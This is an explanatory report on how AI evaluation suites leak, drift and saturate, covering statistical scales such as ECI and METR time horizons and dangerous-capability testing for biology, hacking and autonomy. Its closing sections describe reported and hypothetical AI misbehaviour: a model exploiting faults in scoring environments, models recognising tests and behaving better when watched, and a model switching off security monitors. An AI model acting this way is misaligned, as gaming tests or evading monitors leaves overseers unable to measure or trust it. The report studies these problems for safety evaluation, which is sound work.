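Web search creates another leak during the test. A model may find an item's solution online, and its queries may reveal the item to the search company. Evaluators can disconnect the test computer from the internet, but the results may then underestimate what attackers could do with a connected model. In LLMEval-Fair, web search raised GPT-4o's score from 82.5 to 83.7, and the benefit could be much larger for tasks that depend on recent information. As a compromise, evaluators can give the model stored copies of many web pages, collected before anyone wrote the items. If a test needs the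 live web, they can block pages about the suite, record every query and page, and discard runs in which the model found a solution.

### How scores leak a hidden test

A developer can learn about a hidden test from its scores alone. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the developer can submit answers as often as it likes. It first answers "yes" to everything and gets a score of 53. It then changes the first answer to "no". If the score rises to 54, "no" is correct, and if it falls to 52, "yes" is correct. By repeating this for each question, the developer can get the complete answer key in at most 100 further submissions, without seeing the questions.

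This attack requires control over individual answers, which a developer doesn't have when evaluators run the model themselves. But ordinary product development can leak information too. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true pass rate of 50%, and tests each on the same 100 hidden items. The standard error of each score is five points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, by luck. With 1,000 items, it will score about 53%. A developer who keeps the best version and reports its score overstates its ability, even though the items remain secret. Basing the next 20 versions on the best one and repeating the process gradually fits the model to this particular test.

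The same thing can happen with a safety test. If a model breaks into a neighbouring server in 1% of maintenance jobs, it has a 37% chance of passing a test that requires 100 runs without a break-in. Suppose the developer makes minor changes that do not affect this rate and retests until a version passes. The chance of a pass within five attempts is 90%. The developer then knows which version to submit for release, even though no test item has leaked.

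Evaluators can limit the number of scored attempts and report how many there were. They can also require more clean runs per attempt. A single attempt needs 299 clean runs to rule out a 1% rate with 95% confidence. If the developer has five attempts, each needs 457 to keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5%.

Evaluators can also reveal less about results by reporting a rounded score or, to reveal even less, only a pass or fail. Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, a rule for machine-learning competitions under which organisers publish a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin, so small lucky gains bring no feedback. But developers need details to repair a dangerous behaviour, so evaluators can give them full feedback on one set of items during development and use a second set only for the final decision. LLMEval-Fair's random samples worked in a similar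 way while its bank was private, because a version that did well by luck on one sample had no advantage on the next.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Secrecy makes it harder to check whether a test is any good. Chen and colleagues note that when answers are hidden, researchers have to rely on a central evaluator and have difficulty analysing errors or reproducing results. A maintainer could also favour a company, for instance by leaving out tasks its models fail.

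Esposito and Zhang propose that maintainers keep the live items private but disclose who governs the suite, how they produce items and choose experts, how they test for contamination, and when they retire items. Regulators who rely on a suite would also require the date of its last substantial update and the distribution of its items' difficulty. The organisation that runs the suite would be independent of the companies whose models are tested. This is still a proposal, although many suites already follow parts of it.

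Their argument uses a simple equation for how a suite's validity, B, changes from one period to the next:

B_(t+1) = (1 − δ)B_t + A

Here δ is the share of validity lost in each period as models improve and items become exposed, and A is the validity that renewal adds. If both are constant, validity B settles at A/δ. With invented values of A = 0.24 and δ = 0.3, B settles at 0.8. If publishing the items doubled δ to 0.6, B would settle at 0.4 unless the maintainers also doubled the rate of renewal. Public procedures, by contrast, raise A because they make the maintainers more accountable.

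These results follow from the assumptions about what each kind of openness does. Publishing items also lets outsiders find mistakes, an important benefit that the equation omits. Outsiders could audit SWE-bench Pro because its tasks were public, while many errors in FrontierMath's mostly private problems remained until OpenAI noticed some of them. Public procedures would not have revealed a wrong answer in a particular problem. If publishing items raises A as well as δ, the best degree of secrecy depends on how many faults outsiders would find and how quickly the items would leak.

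Maintainers can get some of this scrutiny without publishing live items. They can let independent experts inspect the items under a confidentiality agreement, ideally ones who did not help write them and do not work for a company under test. They can also publish a random sample of items, which they then have to replace. The sample lets outsiders estimate the fault rate. If reviewers find no faults in 60 randomly chosen items, for example, the fault rate in a large bank is probably below 5%.

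Maintainers can also publish items when they retire them, as ArxivRoll does. Outsiders then discover faults too late to prevent a wrong decision, but in time to correct the record and improve the next set. To show that nobody altered the items in the meantime, maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file of items, before the test. Once the file is public, anyone can recompute the hash, and even a one-character change to an item or its answer would produce a different one.

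## Comparing scores when the test items change

Suppose the maintainers of the 100 simulated servers retire 40 of them and write 40 replacements. The best model in spring passed 50 servers, and the best model in autumn passes 65. The autumn model may be better at breaking in, or the new servers may be easier. Comparing the two models on the 60 servers that stayed in the suite can help separate these explanations. If both models passed 30 of those, then the spring model passed 20 of the 40 retired servers and the autumn model passed 35 of the 40 new ones, so the whole gain came from the replacements.

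If the replacements are instead harder than the old servers, a better model may get the same score as its predecessor. Reaching a danger threshold of 70 servers out of 100 then requires more ability than the people who set it intended, so the warning comes late.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory separates the two explanations. Statisticians developed it for educational tests, where students who sit different papers still need comparable marks. It gives each test-taker an ability C and each item a difficulty D, and the chance of success p depends on the difference between them:

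p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D)))

A model has a 50% chance of passing an item when its ability equals the item's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1.2 has a 77% chance of passing an item of difficulty 0 and a 55% chance of passing one of difficulty 1. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by e, or about 2.7.

This formula assumes that every item separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. A second parameter α, the item's discrimination, removes that assumption:

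p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If an item's discrimination α is 2, a model one unit above the item's difficulty passes 88% of the time and a model one unit below passes 12%. If α is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so a pass is only weak evidence of ability. An item with α near or below zero is worth inspecting, because a wrong answer key can make better models fail more often than worse ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the theory to similar audits.

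Software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. The results determine only the differences between these values, because adding 10 to all of them would leave every predicted chance of passing unchanged. Two versions of a suite that maintainers fit separately can therefore have different zero points, and an ability of 1.2 on one version may not equal 1.2 on the other.

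### Anchor items and drift

Anchor items, which maintainers keep in successive versions, connect the scales of the old and new versions. Suppose two anchors have estimated difficulties of 0 and 1 in the old version and −0.5 and 0.5 in the new one. The items have not changed, so the zero point must have moved. Both estimates fell by 0.5, so a model with an ability of 1.2 on the new scale has an ability of 1.7 on the old one.

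Suppose the first anchor has leaked. New models pass it from memory, so its fitted difficulty is −1.5. Its shift is 1.5 while the other anchor's is still 0.5, so the mean shift is 1.0. The maintainers would convert 1.2 to 2.2 and overstate the model's ability by half a unit. For an item of difficulty 1.7, they would predict a 62% chance of success when the true chance is 50%.

With the two-parameter formula, the unit of the scale can change as well as its zero, so maintainers may also match the spread of the anchors. The leak puts the two anchors two units apart instead of one, so the conversion halves every ability before shifting it, and 1.2 becomes 1.35. With this method, the leak hides progress instead of exaggerating it.

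Two anchors can't show which of them has moved, but five often can, as in this invented case:

| Anchor | Old difficulty | Difficulty in the new fit | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | −1 | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| E | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The median shift is 0.5, and anchor A is one unit away from it. The mean shift across all five anchors is 0.7, which gives an ability of 1.9. Without A, the mean shift is 0.5 and the ability is 1.7 again. The maintainers can keep A in the suite as a new item or retire it.

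The shifts also vary by chance. If n independent models each have about a 50% chance of passing an item, the standard error of its difficulty is about 2/√n. With 20 models per version, the standard error is 0.45 for each difficulty estimate and 0.63 for the shift, so anchor A would be off by only 1.6 standard errors. With 100 models, it would be off by 3.5. Exam boards have thousands of students, but evaluators have far fewer models, and repeated runs of the same model are a poor substitute for more models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. In 83% of cases, a system's repeated runs of a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

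When the statistics are too weak to show whether an anchor has leaked, evaluators can test it directly. They can write a closely matched new item, with the same kind of flaw in a different server, and give both items to the same models. A much higher pass rate on the old item suggests a leak. This comparison also works when most of the anchors have leaked together, which shifts the median so that none of them looks unusual.

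Anchor items also become less useful as models improve. Once every model passes an item, the data no longer set a lower limit on its difficulty, so maintainers can't use it to link versions of the test. They then have to link each version to the one before it through a changing set of anchors, and the errors build up. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.2, a chain of nine links has a standard error of 0.6.

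Exam boards have long used anchor items and checked them for drift. Some AI suites already keep enough items to try this. LiveBench, for example, retains about five-sixths of its questions at each monthly update. But the formal method is borrowed from educational testing and offered here as an illustration.

### Rerunning older models

Maintainers can instead rerun a few older reference models on every new version of the suite. If a reference model has an ability of 1.0 on the old scale and 0.5 on the new one, the shift is again 0.5. This method needs no repeated items, and a model with frozen parameters can't learn from leaked ones. It also works for propensities, where evaluators can test the previous version of a model alongside the new one, as they would after an alarm.

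In January 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, enlarged its suite of software tasks from 170 to 228 and retested older models (METR, 2026). METR uses the suite to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from nine minutes to four, although the model was the same. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise between runs, and only a small share to its new testing software.

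Outside evaluators can't rerun a hosted reference model once its developer withdraws it. Open-weight models avoid this problem because evaluators can store the files, but they may be weaker than the models that matter most. A reference model that fails almost every new item reveals little about how hard the items are. Evaluators should therefore refresh the reference set too, running each model alongside its successor before the old one becomes unavailable.

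Evaluators also have to test the reference model under the same conditions on old and new items. Better tools can raise an old model's score, so evaluators should rerun it with its original tools to link the two sets of scores, and test it with new tools separately. If contamination let the reference model pass some old items from memory, its score will fall on fresh ones, making those items look harder than they are and newer models look more capable than they are.

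A relative score avoids some of this work. Zhang and colleagues built a relative ranking into LLMEval-Fair, whose questions differ from run to run. A ranking can show which model ranks first, but not whether that model has crossed a fixed danger threshold.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works on a much larger scale, using models tested on several benchmarks to link 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single one covers the whole history of progress. If many models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second is harder. The index can then compare an old model tested only on the first with a new model tested only on the second.

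Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the two-parameter formula above, but with a whole benchmark instead of an item and an expected score instead of the chance of success. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty more sharply, while WeirdML remains useful over a wider range.

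Epoch AI fits the abilities, difficulties and slopes together with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each. It reports the mean and a 90% interval for every model. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two scores have no uncertainty, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to them. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty as a reason for adopting this method.

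The uncertainty in these scores is large compared with the gaps between competing models. One set of estimates from Epoch AI puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The same analysis finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the interval spans about four months of progress.

Scores also change after publication, because new results alter the whole fit. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra first with 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 164. In *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166, level with Gemini 4 Argon and behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. This two-point gain equals GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in Lee's analysis. Comparisons between models should therefore use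 scores from the same edition of the index.

### METR's time horizon

METR ties difficulty to something outside the test, the time a skilled person needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have no usable measurement, so an expert's value takes its place. Each model attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve for each model:

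ln(p / (1 − p)) = u − v log₂ t

Here t is the human time in minutes, and u and v are parameters fitted for that model. The right-hand side is zero when the chance of success is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(u/v). If u is 6 and v is 1, the horizon is 64 minutes. At 80% reliability, the same model's horizon is about 25 minutes. Both figures are human times, and the model itself usually works for much less time.

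This method is attractive for a changing suite. A new task needs no anchor, because a ten-hour task counts as a ten-hour task in every version. The method works only if human time predicts difficulty for AI the same way across the whole range of task lengths, which Nguyen and Fithian doubt. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve, which predicted results on held-out tasks better. The curve was almost flat between two and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains.

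In other fields, human time may not predict AI success at all. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR found a low correlation between the two in video understanding, and that another group found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. An evaluator who wants a time horizon for biology would first have to show that the relationship holds there.

The horizons also depend on choices in the analysis. METR (2026) found that correcting a modelling mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, although the model's high scores on those tasks looked legitimate. METR also estimated that allowing for errors in the human times might reduce the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction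 between zero and 60%.

A separate correction, for failed human attempts, works in the opposite direction. It raised horizons by 28–47% in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. The trend is therefore better established than any single horizon, but whether a model crosses a danger threshold set in hours depends on that model's own horizon.

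### Where the scales run out

Both scales need tasks that the best models sometimes fail. According to Understanding AI, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extends the range and adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take humans far longer (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6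 Astra at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. The 16-hour limit therefore applies to the older suite.

The link between difficulty and human time is harder to check for longer tasks, since few people can spend weeks on a task just to time it. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between time and difficulty may become unusually flat or steep beyond the current range. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests that AI judges could estimate difficulty instead, but expects that many new measures would not be expressed in human hours. METR might then be able to tell how much AI speeds up research without knowing whether a model's horizon exceeds 200 hours.

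The ECI has no maximum, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Under its formula, a score of 100% implies infinite ability, so Epoch AI counts it as 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, that implies an ability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, whereas counting it as 99% would imply 22. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) describes how the index depends on this choice. Epoch AI also includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The index can keep rising only as long as there are benchmarks hard enough for the leading models.

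### When a threshold depends on the unit

Some decisions depend on how fast scores rise. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR investigated Anthropic and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence was progress on the ECI. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

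Comparing rates of progress over time requires a point at the top of the scale to represent the same improvement as a point lower down. Suppose an index used to rise by 14 points a year and now rises by 28. If newly added benchmarks have stretched the upper part of the scale by a third, the real rate is 21 of the old points a year, or 1.5 times the earlier rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), proposes a way to detect accelerations. Epoch AI acknowledges that the paper focused on a single abrupt change, while real accelerations may be gradual.

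Weak links between old and new tests add to the problem. According to the online entry *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has an internal version of the index that covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the public and internal data, so the internal scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. A suite with too few anchors has the same weakness.

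### More than one ability

All these scales give a model a single number, which assumes that ability is one quantity. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that, under the two-parameter formula, a more able model is more likely to succeed on every item. Real models don't follow this rule. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. METR's update found a similar split, with rapid gains on tasks that a program can check and weaker results on judgement. When models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, the researchers judged none of the evaluations useful.

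A single overall score can obscure a large gain in one dangerous skill. Suppose five of the 100 servers require the model to switch off a security monitor. An older model passes 50 servers, including one of those five. A newer model passes the same 49 others and all five with monitors, for a total of 54. If all the servers are equally difficult, estimated ability rises from 0 to 0.16, with a standard error of 0.2. The overall score therefore shows no clear change, although success at evading security has risen from one server in five to all five.

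Evaluators can look for such cases by comparing a model's results on each group of items with what its overall ability predicts. An ability of 0.16 implies a 54% chance of passing each server, so the chance of passing all five servers with monitors is about 5%. Among 20 groups of items, evaluators should expect one result that unusual by luck, so they need to write more items for the suspicious skill and test it again. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions* builds this comparison into the statistics by placing models and items on a map and predicting that a model will do better on nearby items than its overall ability implies.

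An automatic drift check could lead maintainers to discard evidence of a new danger. If every new model becomes good at switching off monitors, the anchor items that test this skill will seem to have become easier, just as they would if they had leaked. Before dropping them, maintainers should test the models on new, closely matched items. If the models do equally well on those, the skill has probably improved and should have its own score.

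A single index can still show the overall speed of progress and compare models that have few tests in common. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering alongside its overall index. Its researchers also compare models on cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. Separate scales are safer for danger thresholds, but they need many more items. Five items of suitable difficulty measure a skill with a standard error of about 0.9 units, and 100 items reduce it to 0.2. Covering 20 skills at that precision requires about 2,000 items.

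## Refreshing tests for biological, hacking and autonomy risks in practice

Developers of the most capable AI models test each new one for skills that could cause mass harm. The main ones are helping people make biological weapons, breaking into computer systems, and doing AI research without human supervision, which developers classify as an autonomy risk. They publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. By February 2026, Anthropic's best model was passing most of its automated tests in all three fields, so the company had to judge the danger in other ways.

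### Why a pass settles so little

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A rule-out test is a task that any model above a danger threshold should be able to do, so a model that fails is below the threshold, while a model that passes could be on either side. Most of Anthropic's tests were of this kind. A rule-in test is harder and requires reliable performance on work that would itself be concerning. The chief executive and a designated officer weigh all the evidence, so passing a rule-in test does not by itself determine whether a model is above the threshold.

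Suppose that 10% of new models have a dangerous skill and that 95% of those would pass a certain test. If only 10% of harmless models pass, a failure cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 0.6%. Once later models improve and 90% of the harmless ones pass too, a pass raises that chance only from 10% to 10.5%, so evaluators learn little from it.

A model's failure on a test is good evidence that it lacks a capability only if the evaluators tried hard to make it succeed. Anthropic therefore also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and for many tests it reports the best score of any version.

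Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with stricter and looser safeguards, reports a test of the model's ability to run influence campaigns. A helpful-only version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of people. That reading is fair, but it means a new model's score on the test is unlikely to affect the decision.

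Anthropic's policy has moved in the same direction. The version adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. An overall assessment can include evidence that no single test provides, but it is harder for outsiders to check. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic's latest decision on biology but asks what higher number would have changed it.

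### Biology: question sets and expert scores

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biology tests of eight developers in June 2025. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They found no published biology tests for xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

Three question sets were the most common. The Virology Capabilities Test, by the non-profit SecureBio, covers troubleshooting in laboratory work, which requires know-how that is hard to find online. LAB-Bench covers general research tasks, such as reading figures and spotting errors in protocols. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy tests hazardous knowledge with textbook-style questions. LAB-Bench and the Proxy were already largely saturated.

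Anthropic still used the virology test in September 2026, along with two long tasks in which an agent plans how to obtain a pathogen. It treats a score above 80% on the long tasks as notable.

| Test | Human experts | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22% | 48% | 58% |
| Long virology task 1 | None reported | 79% | 81% |
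| Long virology task 2 | None reported | 90% | 87% |
| Creative biology questions | 14% | 60% | No longer among the listed tests |

Small differences between these scores mean little. Anthropic updated its version of the virology test during 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version (59% to 56%) but lower on the new one (55% to 59%).

SecureBio now computes all its scores through one standard pipeline and publishes them on a live dashboard. The dashboard covers models from nine companies on more than a dozen measures, adds newer tests for agents, and combines the scores into an index using the method of the Epoch Capabilities Index. SecureBio also intends to use it to detect when a test saturates. This is probably the closest thing to a continuously refreshed suite in use for biology.

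Anthropic plans to retire another SecureBio test, which checks whether a model can design genetic material that DNA suppliers' screening would miss. No model has done this reliably, but Anthropic warns that the grading may reject workable answers and accept useless ones, so a low score is weak evidence that the ability is absent. The company also changed its definition of a highly concerning result. In February, beating every screening method for one pathogen was enough, while in September the model had to succeed with all ten pathogens, so the verdicts in the two system cards are not directly comparable.

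Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one covers models that can help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the company already treats its leading models as having crossed it. The higher one, as worded in September, covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. The question sets mainly test for the lower threshold, so even perfectly refreshed sets would not settle whether a model has crossed the higher one.

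### What written answers leave out

According to Ho and Berg, written tests omit several obstacles to making a weapon. Some laboratory skills can only be learned through hands-on practice. The equipment is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, and the maker has to test and correct the work in the physical world. People who doubt that language models add much to the danger usually cite these obstacles.

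The objection has limits, because virologists don't rank manual skill far above other obstacles and many people already have access to laboratories, as Ho and Berg point out. They conclude that the tests did not show that amateurs could build a weapon with a model's help, but that nobody could rule it out. They consider Anthropic's 2025 decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 largely justified on those grounds.

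Human uplift studies measure more directly how much a model helps people, because they compare people who have the model with people who don't. In one trial for Claude Opus 4.6, 20 biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological workflows. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. Expert graders judged no plan to be clearly highly creative or clearly likely to succeed. The trial found no significant difference between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, though with so few participants it could have missed a modest one.

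Such trials are hard to repeat in the same form. Anthropic also asked experts to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and counted critical failures out of a possible 18. The group using Claude Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4 failures. The group using Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6, and the group using Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 5.6. Groups with more time had fewer failures, so the results can't show which model helped most. Anthropic acknowledges that the conditions may explain some of the differences. It had also changed the danger threshold from an average below 4.5 failures to one below 1.8, which is harder to reach. All three groups averaged too many failures to meet either threshold.

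By September, the company was testing whether the model could replace a specialist. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the teams with plant-disease specialists from those with general microbiologists, and the best team with a general microbiologist beat a specialist team on every measure. Specialists still noticed some technical problems that the model had missed. Mowshowitz quotes the graders' estimate that the work in the November exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

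Models score further below the maximum on expert ratings than on the question sets, but the ratings are noisy. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 for the help it provided. Two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet placed an Anthropic model at the level of a world-leading specialist.

Trials in real laboratories would address the doubts about manual skill. Ho and Berg suggest that developers could run them every six months or so instead of for every release. These trials could still mislead, because providing a working laboratory removes an obstacle attackers would face, while a trial that lasts a few weeks gives participants less time and motivation than attackers would have.

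### Hacking: from puzzles to networks

Most early hacking tests resembled the 100 simulated servers, with one staged target and one planted flaw at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost all of Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, with 30 attempts at each, and scored 66% on another suite, CyberGym, with a single attempt. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer track progress with its existing tests, and its staff had already seen the model do things that the tests did not measure.

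Tests saturate sooner when models are allowed 30 attempts. A model that solves a puzzle in one of every ten attempts, on average, has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30. Also reporting the first-attempt success rate can keep a suite informative for longer, although the 30-attempt rate is closer to what a patient attacker can do.

The newer tests use longer attacks in more realistic settings. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* describes a benchmark that the testing company Irregular released in late June 2026. The benchmark tests whether a model can run its own code on a remote machine, gain extra privileges there, and reach a restricted network. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that new tests should also measure how much effort and money an attack takes. Armadin sells continuous security testing, so it would benefit if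 people believed public tests were useless. But his suggestion has a practical advantage, because the effort and money needed can keep falling after the success rate reaches 100%.

The hacking section of Anthropic's September system card contains none of the suites from February. It reports results on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym, and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Opus 5 on all four. At least one of the new suites is already saturated, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has scored 100% on ExploitBench.

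Fresh hacking test items are expensive. The testing company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a popular benchmark, using serious software flaws that nobody had published. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said he would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each on a market where governments also bid, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. A suite of 100 would cost $5 million to $10 million. Each flaw would also stop being fresh once the software's maker fixed it or a model's developer saw it in the test logs.

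### Autonomy: from tasks to a staff survey

In February, Anthropic's threshold for autonomy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Its automated tests included writing faster code for AI chips and training small models. Opus 4.6 saturated most of them. On one task, it made code run 427 times faster with an experimental set of tools, more than twice the speedup it achieved with the standard set. Anthropic's mark for that task was a speedup of 300 times, equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. The gap between the two results shows how far a test with standard tools can understate what a model can do.

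Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether three months of work on better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. When Anthropic contacted these last five again, each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company reported the result as none out of 16.

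The follow-up may have corrected real misunderstandings, since some of the five had given inconsistent answers. But it went only to people whose answers suggested danger. Asking the other 11 to reconsider would have made the check fairer, because they could have misread the question too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic based its conclusion about risk, not just capability, primarily on this survey. Anthropic called the case more tenuous than for any earlier model.

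By September, Anthropic had changed the question to whether a model can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not, because the company saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress caused by AI, and because the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. A measure of research speed can't saturate as a task can. But it shows a danger only after the danger has begun to affect the company's work, and people can disagree about what caused a speedup. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's decision to treat Mythos 5.2 as below the threshold, because METR had just estimated that AI was nearly doubling the pace of the company's research.

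Outside evaluators also ran short of hard tasks. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to set a quick upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's ability. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set a limit. METR still judged the model unlikely to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of mistakes it had seen the model make. METR published its enlarged suite in November, too late for this decision.

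### When a model exploits the scoring

A test can also fail because the model earns its score by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its suite of software tasks. The model often exploited faults in the test environment or used prohibited methods. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

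The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts. When it counted them as failures, its usual rule, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. When it left them out, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no results. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

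The usual rule of counting cheating as failure lowers the detection probability. Suppose a model could honestly solve 60% of a set of hard tasks but cheats on half of those. Under this rule it scores 30%, half of what it could achieve. For a suite meant to warn of danger, an underestimate like this is worse than an overestimate. Evaluators can reduce the error by closing the loophole, stating the rules more clearly, and running the same tasks again. METR believes the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

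METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both are reasonable evidence, but a judgement based on the trend would be least reliable for a model that departs from it, and early warnings are meant to catch such models.

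### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. If it recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those, each test has at most a 20% chance of revealing misbehaviour that would occur on the same job in real use. Finding a behaviour that occurs in one real job out of 1,000 then takes about 15,000 runs instead of 3,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of runs is enough. This calculation is illustrative and uses a method from disease surveillance.

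Evaluators usually measure how often a model recognises tests by counting how often its reasoning mentions that it may be in one. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol did this far less than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The newer model may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without writing so. In an invented example, an old model recognises 60% of tests and mentions this in 50% of all tests, while a new one recognises 80% and mentions it in 10%. Mentions fall by four-fifths, but the share of tests that go unrecognised also halves, from 40% to 20%, and so does the chance of catching a model that misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise a test.

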